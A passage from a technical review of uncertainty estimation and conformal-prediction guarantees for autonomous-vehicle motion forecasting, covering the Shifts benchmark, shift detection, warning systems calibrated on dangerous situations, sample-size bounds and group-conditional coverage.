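| Original | 2, 6, 0, 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Better ranking | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 3 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Better forecaster | 1, 3, 0, 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The better forecaster has the smallest area even though its confidence score is useless. To separate forecast accuracy from ranking quality, the benchmark reports the mean error next to the area and plots each curve between those for a random and a perfect ranking. Dividing the area by half the mean error gives a measure of the ranking alone, where 100% means a useless score. This measure is rough because its best possible value depends on how unequal the errors are.

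### Errors grew under shift, and confidence did not reveal it

The table shows the results for five behavioural-cloning networks.

| Measure | Dry Moscow | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the true path | 1.03 m | 1.30 m |
| Mean error (benchmark's measure) | 57.8 | 95.0 |
| Area under the curve | 9.2 | 16.9 |
| Area as a share of a useless score's | 32% | 35% |

The mean error rose by 65% under distribution shift, but the confidence score ranked forecasts by error almost as well as it did without the shift. In the new cities, most forecasts with large errors still had low confidence scores.

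However, the score did not detect the shift. The usual measure of detection is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a random forecast from the new cities has lower confidence than a random one from Moscow. The five networks reached 52%, where 50% is chance. Malinin and colleagues suggest that other drivers' intentions are so uncertain everywhere that a new city adds little uncertainty. A vehicle using this score would probably abstain about as often in Tel Aviv as in Moscow, despite the larger errors.

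Disagreement between networks also contributed less than one would expect from the design. Over the whole test, the area for a single behavioural-cloning network, which can't use disagreement, was 38% of the area for a useless score, compared with 32% for five networks. Subtracting an extra penalty for disagreement slightly worsened the five networks' area, from 10.6 to 10.9. The deep imitative model had a lower mean error than behavioural cloning but a larger area, so its confidence scores ranked errors less well.

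The F1 scores that Malinin and colleagues report put bounds on the error rate among accepted forecasts, which the area does not give. They call a forecast acceptable if its error is at most 25, which for a single path means about 1.4 metres off throughout. F1 combines the share of accepted forecasts that are acceptable with the share of acceptable forecasts that are accepted. At an acceptance rate of 95%, F1 was 90.2% in Moscow and 87.5% in the new cities. These scores imply that between 14% and 18% of accepted forecasts were unacceptable in Moscow, and between 18% and 22% in the new cities. Each range assumes that the acceptance threshold was set on data from the same condition.

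### The 2021 challenge

Yandex and its academic partners turned the benchmark into a competition at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. It also had tracks for weather prediction and translation. According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, 50 participants joined the development phase and 17 teams and individuals went on to the evaluation. The area under the error-retention curve decided the ranking. Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*, list the top three results for motion forecasting:

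| Entry | Mean error | Area | Area as a share of a useless score's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-network baseline | 65.1 | 10.57 | 32% |
| First: Postnikov | 15.7 | 2.57 | 33% |
| Second: Pustynnikov and Eremeev | 15.6 | 2.62 | 34% |
| Third: Tseng and colleagues | 61.9 | 8.64 | 28% |

The winner cut the area by three quarters, almost entirely by forecasting better. By the rough measure in the last column, the top two entries ranked their errors no better than the baseline did, and the third-placed entry ranked its errors best. The closest of the winner's five paths was 0.53 metres from the truth on average, compared with 0.82 for the baseline, but the average distance over all five paths, weighted by their probabilities, was worse, at 1.85 metres compared with 1.08.

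Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021), in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, replaced the bird's-eye image with a graph of lanes and vehicle paths. They also replaced the ensemble with one added component, a Gaussian process, which gives high uncertainty to scenes whose internal representation is far from those of the training scenes. Its AUROC for detecting the shift was still only 54%.

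### Separate scores for errors and for shift

*Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) compared several scores on one newer forecaster, measuring error as the weighted average distance from the true path. A random ranking gave an area of 0.536 and a perfect one 0.190. The best score, from a small network trained to predict the forecaster's error, gave 0.232, which closes 88% of the gap between random and perfect. It worked about equally well in Moscow and in the new cities, where its area was 43% and 44% of a random ranking's, respectively.

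As a shift detector, the same score had an AUROC of only 52.3%. The best detector, which modeled how common a scene's internal representation is in the training data, reached 56.8%. But its ranking of errors was close to random, with an area of 0.440. An unfamiliar scene can be easy to forecast, such as a straight empty road in a new city, and a busy Moscow junction can be hard even when it is familiar. Wiederer and colleagues therefore use both scores. Computing both adds 0.14 milliseconds, or 5%, to the running time, whereas an ensemble of five adds 400%.

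In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) raised the AUROC on the same data to 71%. They train an extra network to forecast the second half of a vehicle's observed path from the first half. Because the second half is already known, they can compute the network's error immediately. The error alone detects the shift only about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 51%, so they use the size of its gradient as the score. This measures how sensitive the error is to small changes in the input to the network's last layer.

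An AUROC of 71% is still weak for a safety monitor. If the scores in each condition were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of Moscow scenes would catch about 19% of the shifted scenes. With an AUROC of 56.8%, it would catch about 8%.

A satellite position and a rain sensor would reveal the benchmark's own shift with little need for a learned detector, and an operational design domain (ODD) of "Moscow, dry" would exclude it. Learned detectors matter more for changes that no one listed, such as unusual driving. To test them on such changes, De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data of another dataset, Argoverse, and reached AUROCs of 70% to 79%. But the results varied between runs, and the unfamiliar manoeuvres often had lower scores than familiar ones, so a rule that abstains on high scores would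 often reject the wrong forecasts.

The same method did much better in a driving simulator, where it predicted a learned driving policy's collisions one second ahead. Its AUROC was 96% at both intersections and roundabouts, compared with 68% and 91% for the best competing method. Half of the 2,000 test episodes ended in a collision. In real traffic, where collisions are rare, even a detector this good could produce mostly false alarms.

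A different approach is to monitor the forecaster's recent errors. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds that forecasters alternate between phases of low and high error. Its algorithm adds up errors over time and adapts the alarm threshold to the current phase. The algorithm doesn't need access to the forecaster's internals, but it can't reject the first bad forecast, because it can measure a forecast's error only after the other vehicle has moved.

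### What newer forecasters change

Newer forecasters make smaller errors. In the comparison by Wiederer and colleagues, the closest of the new model's five predicted paths was on average 0.39 metres from the true path in Moscow and 0.47 metres in the unfamiliar cities of the shifted condition. The 2021 baseline averaged 0.78 and 1.01 metres. By this measure, the new model was more accurate in the unfamiliar cities than the baseline was in Moscow, although its error still rose by about 20% under shift.

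Uncertainty estimates have also become faster to compute. The forecaster in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025), which uses traffic rules as prior knowledge and has a built-in uncertainty estimate, takes 7.4 milliseconds per forecast, compared with 5.6 for an older model, CoverNet. *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) separates the uncertainty due to unpredictable traffic from the uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge. Only the latter should grow in a new city, so the separation addresses the difficulty that Malinin and colleagues suspected.

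### A threshold from Moscow in Tel Aviv

A good ranking does not limit the size of the errors. Suppose a forecaster estimates its own error in metres, and the estimate is exactly right in Moscow, but in Tel Aviv every error is 1.5 times the estimate. If the vehicle accepts forecasts with an estimate of up to 1 metre, the accepted errors can reach 1 metre in Moscow and 1.5 metres in Tel Aviv, even though the ranking is perfect in both cities. If the estimates also have the same distribution in both cities, no threshold on them can detect the shift.

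*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) found this pattern outside driving, in data such as concrete strength and engine wear. Under strong shift, ensembles still ranked their errors correctly but underestimated how large the errors were. Intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so only 40% to 75% of the time on average, depending on the method. Tuning on the original data didn't help, because improvements there did not predict improvements under strong shift.

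The acceptance rate can change too. Xie and Alsinglawi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting*, set thresholds to accept 50%, 70% or 90% of forecasts on validation data for electricity, weather and road traffic volumes. On later test data, some of these thresholds accepted no forecasts.

An error bound certified in Moscow does not carry over to Tel Aviv either, so a developer needs scenes from Tel Aviv to certify one there. Labeling these scenes takes fairly little work, because the car's sensors record the paths that other vehicles actually take. As with camera frames, the developer should count only one forecast per scene and use scenes from separate drives.

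The benchmark's test set has 3,322 scenes from Tel Aviv. If the scenes were independent and the baseline made unacceptable forecasts in about 20% of the accepted ones, as in the shifted condition overall, the certified upper bound on that rate would be about 21% at 95% confidence. A bound of 1% would require a much stricter acceptance threshold or a much better forecaster.

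## A driver warning system calibrated on fifty dangerous situations

A small forecast error about a car that is cutting in can matter far more than a large one about a car far behind the vehicle. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, therefore bound a different error from the ones above, the share of dangerous situations in which a warning system gives no warning. They call a system safe at level 5% if it misses at most 5% of those situations. The method needs few examples of dangerous situations, and most of their tests used about 50.

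The system in the experiments alerts a human driver. In an automated vehicle, the same alert could trigger abstention and a fallback.

### From a forecast to a warning

A forecaster called Trajectron++ predicts where another road user will be, and the system computes a safety score from the prediction. The score is the predicted distance between the driver's car and the other road user, weighted so that a car in the direction of travel counts as closer than one equally far to the side. After the event, applying the same formula to the actual positions gives the true score, and the situation is unsafe if that score is below a fixed danger limit.

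The calibration works as follows:

1. Collect recorded situations, each with a predicted score and a true score.
2. Keep only the unsafe ones. Call their number $M$.
3. For a new situation, find the rank of its predicted score among the $M$ predicted scores, from lowest to highest. The rank is between 1 and $M+1$, and a random draw breaks ties.
4. Warn if the rank divided by $M+1$ is at most $1-\varepsilon$.

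With 50 unsafe examples and $\varepsilon$ = 5%, the system warns whenever the predicted score is below the 48th lowest of the 50 examples' predicted scores. The rank is 0.95 × 51 = 48.45, rounded down. Suppose the danger limit is 10 metres and the 48th lowest predicted distance is 14 metres. The system then warns at any predicted distance under 14 metres, and the extra 4 metres make up for forecasts that were too optimistic.

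The proof is the rank argument of split conformal prediction, applied to unsafe situations alone. If a new situation is unsafe and exchangeable with the 50 calibration examples, its predicted score is equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks. The system misses it at ranks 49, 50 and 51, which has a probability of 3/51, or 5.9%. In general,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{no warning} \mid \text{unsafe}) \le \varepsilon + \frac{1}{M+1}$$

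The last term allows for rounding, since ranks are whole numbers, and raises the guarantee in the example to 7.0%. To guarantee 5%, a developer subtracts the term first and runs the procedure with $\varepsilon$ = 3.0%. The system then warns up to rank 49 and misses 2/51, or 3.9%, of dangerous situations.

The calibration uses only dangerous situations, so the bound still holds if danger becomes more or less frequent. Developers can also seek out dangerous situations deliberately. But the dangers must be of the same kind as those on the road. If most of the calibration examples involve cars braking ahead, the bound does not apply to a road where cyclists emerge from between parked vans.

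The bound on the miss rate holds for any score, but a poor score causes more false alarms. Luo and colleagues showed this with a system that warns when a robot arm is about to drop an object. With the original score and $\varepsilon$ = 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

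### The tests on recorded driving

Luo and colleagues used two public driving datasets. The first, nuScenes, has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. The second, from the ride-hailing company Lyft, has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each. Because the paths within a scene are related, they drew one path at random from each scene. They pooled and shuffled the available scenes, split them into calibration and test data, and averaged the results over 100 such splits.

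The nuScenes calibration data contained 50 to 70 unsafe examples. The average miss rate stayed within the bound, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. The Lyft data, with about 50 unsafe examples, gave similar results.

These results use a weak definition of danger. A situation counted as "unsafe" if another road user came too close on the weighted scale, even if nobody had to brake hard or crashed. The nuScenes calibration split has only 105 scenes, so with one path per scene, roughly half to two thirds of the situations counted as unsafe. The limit for Lyft was stricter, and its calibration split has about 2,400 scenes, so about 2% of situations were unsafe.

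A false alarm rate of 1% would also be a bigger problem if danger were rare. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is unsafe. A system that warns in 1% of the safe ones would then give about 100 false alarms for every real danger, and a driver may soon learn to ignore it. An automated vehicle that stopped at each alarm would make as many unnecessary stops.

The shuffling guaranteed exchangeability, because it randomly mixed the recordings from Boston and Singapore, in whatever weather they contain, across both sides of each split. The tests therefore confirm the method's arithmetic on real forecasts, but they do not measure what happens when a vehicle calibrated in Boston drives in Singapore. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set after a shift in conditions, which is feasible when 50 examples are enough. However, someone still has to notice the shift, and the vehicle has no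 valid bound until the new examples have been collected.

Like marginal coverage, the bound is an average, so the system could miss most dangers in the rain and still meet its target overall. Luo and colleagues leave guarantees for separate conditions, such as rain, to future work. A 5% guarantee for rain alone would need a separate set of unsafe examples from rainy drives.

### Why one example per scene

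Drawing one path per scene keeps related frames out of the calibration data. At test time, the method only needs each new situation, taken alone, to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. The bound therefore applies to each situation even if several come from one trip and are related to one another. However, it does not limit how many of them the system may miss together.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from single moments to whole runs. A person watches a robot and stops each run when it becomes unsafe, and only this final state enters the calibration data. If the system gives no warning during an unsafe run, it also gives none at the final state, so the miss rate for runs is no higher than the miss rate for final states. In simulation, a small drone collided in 52% of its original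 flights. With a warning system calibrated on 25 unsafe runs and a permitted miss rate of 20%, it had no collisions in 50 test flights. The guarantee for whole runs does not cover false alarms, because a longer run gives the system more chances to raise one.

### How many dangerous situations a guarantee needs

The minimum sample size for a finite prediction set applies here to unsafe examples. A system that ever withholds a warning misses at least one of the $M+1$ ranks, so guaranteeing a miss rate of $\alpha$ requires

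$$M \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

Calibration requires at least 19 examples of dangerous situations to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, 999 for 0.1% and 999,999 for one in a million. With fewer examples, the system can guarantee the target only by always warning.

Luo and colleagues also prove a more gradual version, in which any rule that uses only the order of the scores has a false alarm rate of at least $1 - (M+1)\alpha$. With $M = 50$ unsafe examples and a target of $\alpha = 0.1\%$, at least 94.9% of safe situations would trigger an alarm, however good the forecaster is.

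The examples must be dangerous situations, so collecting them can require a lot of driving. If one 20-second scene in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer has to record about 1,000 hours of driving to collect 19 examples, 56,000 hours to collect 999, and 56 million hours to collect 999,999. These figures assume that scenes are independent, but consecutive scenes from one drive are not.

A very low overall risk does not always require an equally low miss rate, because most driving is not dangerous. Feldman and colleagues point out that the probability of an unsafe run without a warning is at most the miss rate times the probability of an unsafe run. If one scene in 10,000 is dangerous and the system misses 1% of those, an unannounced danger occurs in one scene in a million. A miss rate of 1% needs only 99 unsafe examples. For each vehicle, however, that is still one unannounced danger every 5,600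 hours. The calculation also needs a reliable estimate of how often danger occurs, and that frequency changes with the road and the weather.

### Whether stronger guarantees need far more data

The conformal bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, whereas the certified bounds on selective risk apply to a single system with a stated confidence. Statisticians call the second kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. If a miss rate is at most 5% with 95% confidence, "probably" refers to the 95% and "approximately" to the 5%.

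Luo and colleagues argue that PAC guarantees need far more data, in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which for a system with no observed misses requires

$$M \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a miss rate of 5% and 95% confidence ($\delta$ = 5%), the result is 600 unsafe examples. The paper describes the inequality as the tightest possible up to constants.

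That is true for miss rates near one half, but not for rates near zero, where the number of misses varies much less from sample to sample. With no misses, the exact binomial bound requires only 59 independent examples, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%. So the PAC guarantee requires about three times the conformal minimum of 19 examples, not the more than thirty times given by Hoeffding's inequality.

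| Miss rate | Conformal minimum | Exact bound, 95% confidence, no misses | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 3.0 million | 1.5 trillion |

The factor of three stays almost the same in every row, because both requirements grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$. The gap between the two kinds of guarantee is much smaller than the comparison by Luo and colleagues suggests. They are right that 30 examples cannot support a PAC guarantee of 5%, since even catching all 30 dangers gives a bound of 9.5%.

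Tuning a single score threshold on the data requires no more examples than checking a fixed one. Hulsman (2022) sets out the exact rule in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, building on work by the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941. With 59 unsafe examples, the developer sets the threshold at the highest of the 59 predicted scores and needs no further correction.

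This choice causes more false alarms because the single most misleading example sets the threshold. Discarding that example while keeping the guarantee requires 93 examples in all, and discarding the four most misleading requires 181. With 59 examples, the ordinary conformal rule for a 5% miss rate sets the threshold at the third-highest score. The system then misses 5% of dangers on average, but has a 43% chance of a true miss rate above 5%. Setting the threshold at the highest score instead reduces that chance to just under 5% and the average miss rate to 1.7%.

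*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) judges conformal prediction less favourably. It compares the method with the exact binomial bound on a simulated oscillator, at a failure probability of one in a billion. The binomial method certified an error rate of 2.3% with 1,500 examples and 0.7% with 15,000, compared with 2.8% and 0.8% for the conformal method. The difference arises because the data determine how many misses to allow, so the conformal method has to account for every possible number. If the developer fixes that number beforehand, the two formulas agree.

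### Coverage for a single calibration set

These probabilities come from a beta distribution, like the Beta(90, 10) distribution of the position forecaster's coverage. Each of the forecaster's 99 independent calibration errors has a percentile in the whole population, and these percentiles behave like 99 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The disc's radius is the 90th smallest error, so the true coverage equals the 90th smallest of these numbers, which follows Beta(90, 10).

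Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, calculate that with 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, about 46% of predictors have a true coverage below 90%, and about 10% have one below 86%. The variance of the coverage is roughly inversely proportional to the number of calibration examples. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 examples, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. A developer can easily record 1,000 ordinary forecasts but would find it much harder to record 1,000 dangerous situations.

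With 50 unsafe examples and $\varepsilon$ = 5%, the true miss rate of the warning system follows a Beta(3, 48) distribution. Its mean is 5.9%, the same value the rank argument gives. But the system in the car has a 31% chance of missing more than the guaranteed 7.0% of unsafe situations, and an 11% chance of missing more than 10%.

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, observed the same effect in a toy problem where a robot sees one random number and fails if the sum of that number and a second, hidden one exceeds a limit. They calibrated many failure predictors with Luo and colleagues' method, each on a fresh data set, with a target miss rate of 5%. The average miss rate was below 5%, as the theory requires. But the rates varied so much that one standard deviation above the average was over the target, and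 many individual predictors exceeded it.

Hulsman's rule reduces the share of bad predictors by moving the threshold, at least when the examples are independent and the system compares one score with one threshold. Farid and colleagues describe this reduction as non-trivial in conformal prediction. Their own method solves a harder problem, since it trains a neural network to predict failures and bounds its error. It also uses much more data. For a drone that avoids obstacles, they used 20,000 simulated environments and certified that the predictor was wrong in at most 12.8% of runs, while the measured rate was 10.1%. Failures were common in this test, as the drone crashed in about a quarter of its runs without the predictor. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a success rate of 99.9% might need a very large number of samples.

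The beta distributions above assume independent calibration examples and no distribution shift. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that if either assumption fails, the coverage of a calibrated predictor need not follow these distributions. Calibrating on fifty dangerous situations from one week of driving in one city could therefore give a wider spread than Beta(3, 48) indicates.

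### One driver and a fleet

Luo and colleagues accept that their guarantee suits some users better than others. Most drivers have at most one collision in their lives, so it hardly matters to them whether the system's misses tend to occur together. It matters more to the owner of a large fleet, because if one miss makes another more likely, the system could fail in many vehicles at once, even though the probability of a miss in each is low.

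They attribute such clusters to related situations on the road. A snowstorm, for example, could mislead every forecaster in a city on the same evening. But the vehicles also share a threshold, which correlates their failures even when their situations are unrelated. Suppose a fleet whose threshold was set from 50 examples meets 1,000 unsafe situations. If misses were independent, each with a probability of 5.9%, the fleet would have about 59 misses, with a standard deviation of 7. Because one calibration set determines the threshold for all vehicles, the standard deviation is about 33. An unlucky set raises the miss rate of the entire fleet until someone recalibrates it. The PAC guarantee limits this second kind of correlation, but not the kind caused by related situations such as a snowstorm.

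As evidence that failures are not highly correlated, Luo and colleagues report how much the miss rate varied over the 100 random splits of the Lyft data. They give variances, all below 0.003, and call them very low. The square roots are easier to compare with the target:

| Setting of $\varepsilon$ | Variance of the miss rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00096 | 3.1 points |
| 4% | 0.0019 | 4.4 points |
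| 6% | 0.0014 | 3.7 points |
| 8% | 0.0023 | 4.8 points |
| 10% | 0.0024 | 4.9 points |

At the two strictest settings, the standard deviation is larger than $\varepsilon$. With about 50 unsafe examples on each side of the split, chance alone would produce a spread of roughly 4 to 6 points, so the figures are consistent with independent failures.

The spread of results across random splits would look much the same even if failures on the road were strongly correlated. A random split makes every ordering of the pooled examples equally likely, however the original drives were related, so the spread depends only on the number of unsafe examples on each side. Drawing one path per scene and shuffling the scenes also separates examples from the same storm, rush hour or difficult junction, where failures would cluster. To measure the risk to a fleet, a developer would have to keep all the examples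 from each day or district together, calibrate on some of these groups and count the misses in the others.

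## Predicting a vehicle's tracking error on straight roads and bends

Automated vehicles never follow their planned path exactly, and they stray further when their steering or brakes are failing. In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026), Reuter, Schubert and colleagues at TU Braunschweig predict before each manoeuvre how far the vehicle will stray, so that it can refuse manoeuvres that need more room than the lane has. The guarantees in the earlier sections averaged over all conditions or over all dangerous situations, whereas this guarantee also holds separately for bends and for straight or gently curving roads.

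### From a quantile network to a refused manoeuvre

The vehicle is MOBILE, a research car that can steer, drive and brake each of its four wheels independently. Its controller adapts when a wheel's steering or motor weakens. A neural network predicts the largest sideways deviation during a manoeuvre. Its inputs are the lane width, the curvature of the road, the speed, the limit on lateral acceleration, the direction of any lane change and the remaining performance of each wheel.

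The prediction is an interval from conformalized quantile regression, a method that Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). For a 90% target it works as follows:

1. Train a network to output two numbers for each input: a value that 5% of deviations fall below and a value that 5% exceed.
2. For each calibration run, compute how far the actual deviation lies outside this interval. If it lies inside, the score is minus the distance to the nearer end.
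3. Take the score at the usual conformal position, the 90% point of the sorted list. Call it $q$.
4. For a new manoeuvre, move both ends of the network's interval outward by $q$, or inward if $q$ is negative.

For the upper number $\theta$ and an actual deviation $y$, the training loss in step 1 is $0.95(y-\theta)$ if $y$ is larger and $0.05(\theta-y)$ if $y$ is smaller. An estimate that is too low therefore adds 19 times as much loss per centimetre as one that is too high, so the total loss is smallest when about one deviation in twenty exceeds the estimate.

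If the network outputs 0.12 to 0.30 metres and $q$ is 0.02 metres, the final interval is 0.10 to 0.32 metres. Its width varies with the input because the network's two outputs do, but $q$ is the same for every manoeuvre. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, prove that under additional assumptions the intervals become as short as possible in large samples. With limited data, a single $q$ corrects only the network's average error. If the network's intervals are too narrow on bends and too wide on straight roads, they remain so after the correction.

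The vehicle compares the upper end of the interval with the free space beside it. In the worked example, the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and a parked car blocks its lane. The lane is 3.47 metres wide and the vehicle 1.96 metres, leaving about 0.75 metres on each side. The vehicle can change lanes at one of five limits on lateral acceleration. It rejects a manoeuvre if the upper end exceeds the free space or reaches 0.675 metres, the deviation at which the simulation stops. The table gives the results with badly degraded steering.

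| Limit on lateral acceleration | Simulated deviation | Predicted upper end | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s² | 0.26 m | 0.45 m | allowed |
| 3.0 m/s² | 0.29 m | 0.49 m | allowed |
| 3.5 m/s² | 0.32 m | 0.49 m | allowed |
| 4.0 m/s² | 0.35 m | 0.56 m | allowed |
| 4.5 m/s² | 0.68 m (cut off) | 0.87 m | refused |

With healthy steering, the upper end for the sharpest lane change is only 0.32 metres. If the vehicle has to refuse every manoeuvre, it brakes to a stop in its own lane, but the guarantee does not cover that stop. The target speeds in the data run from 30 to 50 km/h, so the network has no examples of a vehicle with failing wheels braking to a standstill. Reuter and colleagues do not report how often the rule refuses a manoeuvre that would have succeeded.

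### Coverage on gentle roads and on bends

All the data come from simulation. Reuter and colleagues took 222 road segments from measurements of Braunschweig's inner-city ring road. They simulated 15 manoeuvres on each segment and repeated each manoeuvre with ten wheel states, one healthy and nine randomly degraded, for a total of 33,300 runs. They used 4,000 runs for calibration, 4,000 for testing and the rest for training.

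They then divided the runs into straight roads and bends, counting a segment as a bend if its radius fell below about 333 metres at any point. In a method they call equalized coverage, they trained one network on all the training runs but computed a separate $q$ for each group from that group's calibration runs.

| Calibration | All test runs | Gentle roads | Bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $q$ for all runs | 90.8% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
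| One $q$ per group | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.8% |

The top row implies that about 37% of the test runs were on bends and that these produced about 61% of the misses. Separate calibration removed the difference by widening the intervals on bends and narrowing them on gentle roads. It needed no new network or extra data.

Three details limit what we can conclude from the bottom row. Reuter and colleagues tried many network settings and discarded those whose coverage on the test runs was more than one point away from 90%, so the 90.6% is partly a result of that selection. The percentages also count a deviation below the interval as a miss, although only a deviation above it is dangerous, so the rate of dangerous misses on bends is at most 9.2% and could be about half that. Finally, nine in ten runs had degraded wheels, whereas most real vehicles are healthy most of the time, so the average does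 not reflect a realistic mix of vehicles.

Grouping by severe degradation might have mattered more than grouping by curvature. In a statistical test for uneven scatter, curvature scored 370, while an indicator for runs in which at least two wheel functions had 10% or less of their performance left scored 2,685. Reuter and colleagues chose curvature because it gave the best results in repeated training, but they report no coverage for the badly degraded runs, which the system is meant to handle.

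### The same segments in calibration and testing

Each road segment appears in 150 runs. Reuter and colleagues do not say that they split the data by segment. If they split the runs at random, each segment has about 114 runs in the training set, 18 in the calibration set and 18 in the test set, and every segment almost certainly appears in all three. The inputs include the lane width and the smallest and largest curvature, which together could identify a segment almost as well as its name. The network can therefore learn how the vehicle behaves on each of the 222 segments.

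The 90% guarantee then applies to a new manoeuvre, or a new combination of failures, on a segment that the network already knows. As with frames from one drive, a developer who wants a guarantee for new streets has to count each segment, rather than each run, as one example. Setting aside a sixth of the segments for calibration and using one run from each would give 37 examples, about 14 of them on bends. The 90% threshold for bends would be the largest of those 14 scores, and 14 are too few for a finite threshold at 95%. Even this guarantee would cover only streets like those of the Braunschweig ring road. Reuter and colleagues limit their claims to conditions like those in the data and say that real-world validity needs real-world tests.

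### Why no method can cover every input

The bends in the data have radii from 333 metres down to 25, and coverage on the tightest could be far below 90.8%. Smaller groups would help, and the ideal would be 90% coverage for every combination of curvature, speed and wheel condition. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution of the data. Vovk (2012) proved a quantitative version in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. Suppose a method covers the truth with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at almost every input, whatever the distribution. Then, at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly, such as a precise curvature, its prediction set is infinitely long with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

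The proof works by contradiction, here with a 90% target:

1. Suppose that for some range of curvatures the method gives a finite interval more than 10% of the time.
2. Within that range, choose a set of curvatures so narrow that the data almost never include one. If its probability is one in a million, 4,000 examples include a member only 0.4% of the time.
3. Imagine a second world that is identical except that, within the narrow set, deviations are spread over an enormous range.
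4. Data from the two worlds look the same, so the method gives a finite interval in the narrow set almost as often in the second world. There, that interval nearly always misses. The method therefore misses more than 10% of the time in the narrow set, which breaks its promise.

The simulation stops at 0.675 metres, so the simulated deviations cannot be infinite and step 3 needs a small change. If every deviation in the narrow set equals the cut-off, the same argument shows that the interval must contain the cut-off at least 90% of the time. The vehicle would then have to refuse at least nine manoeuvres in ten, averaged over possible data sets, even on a straight road with healthy wheels.

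The result does not apply to inputs that recur exactly, such as a road-type code, because a developer can collect many examples of each value. It also does not rule out methods that make stronger assumptions. For example, Lei and Wasserman show that if the distribution changes smoothly with the input, coverage at each input can approach the target as the amount of data grows, although this does not guarantee the target coverage for any given amount of data.

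A weaker guarantee, studied in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019), is coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the marginal coverage to $1-\alpha\delta$. For 90% coverage in every group of at least 1%, this method requires an overall miss rate of at most 0.1%. Even if all those misses fall in a single group of 1%, its miss rate is only 10%.

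Barber and colleagues prove that, for inputs that never recur exactly, no method can do essentially better than this. Their proof again relies on what cannot be learned from the data. Since no two runs have exactly the same inputs, the inputs alone can identify any group of past runs, including those that strayed furthest. A method that covers every group has to cover that one too, so its intervals must be wide enough to include rare, large deviations. If the deviations had a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere, 99.9% intervals would be about twice as wide as 90% intervals.

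### Named groups, overlapping groups and weights

Guarantees become practical when developers list the groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, developers can calibrate each one separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. Reuter and colleagues' equalized coverage is an example. According to *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023), the guarantee holds in each group as long as the data within that group are exchangeable, and each group can have its own score.

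The groups can also depend on the outcome. Vovk calibrated a spam filter's prediction sets at a 5% miss rate, but they missed 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of genuine email on average over eight splits. Calibrating separately for spam and genuine email brought both rates to about 5%. The driver warning system of Luo and colleagues uses the same method, calibrating only on dangerous situations.

Conditions on the road usually overlap, since a run can be on a bend, in rain and at night all at once. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing a threshold for each group that contains the new input and taking the largest, which is safe but can make the intervals very wide. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead make the threshold a sum, with one term for each group the input belongs to. They fit the terms with the same lopsided loss that trains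 a quantile network, and include the new input in the fit with a trial value for its unknown score. At the best fit, the misses in each group balance at a rate of $\alpha$, apart from a correction for scores exactly at the threshold. The new input is exchangeable with the others, so its own miss probability within a group is also at most $\alpha$. With $n$ calibration examples and $K$ groups, coverage in a group $G$ satisfies

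$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \text{coverage in } G \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{K}{(n+1)\,\mathbb{P}(G)}$$

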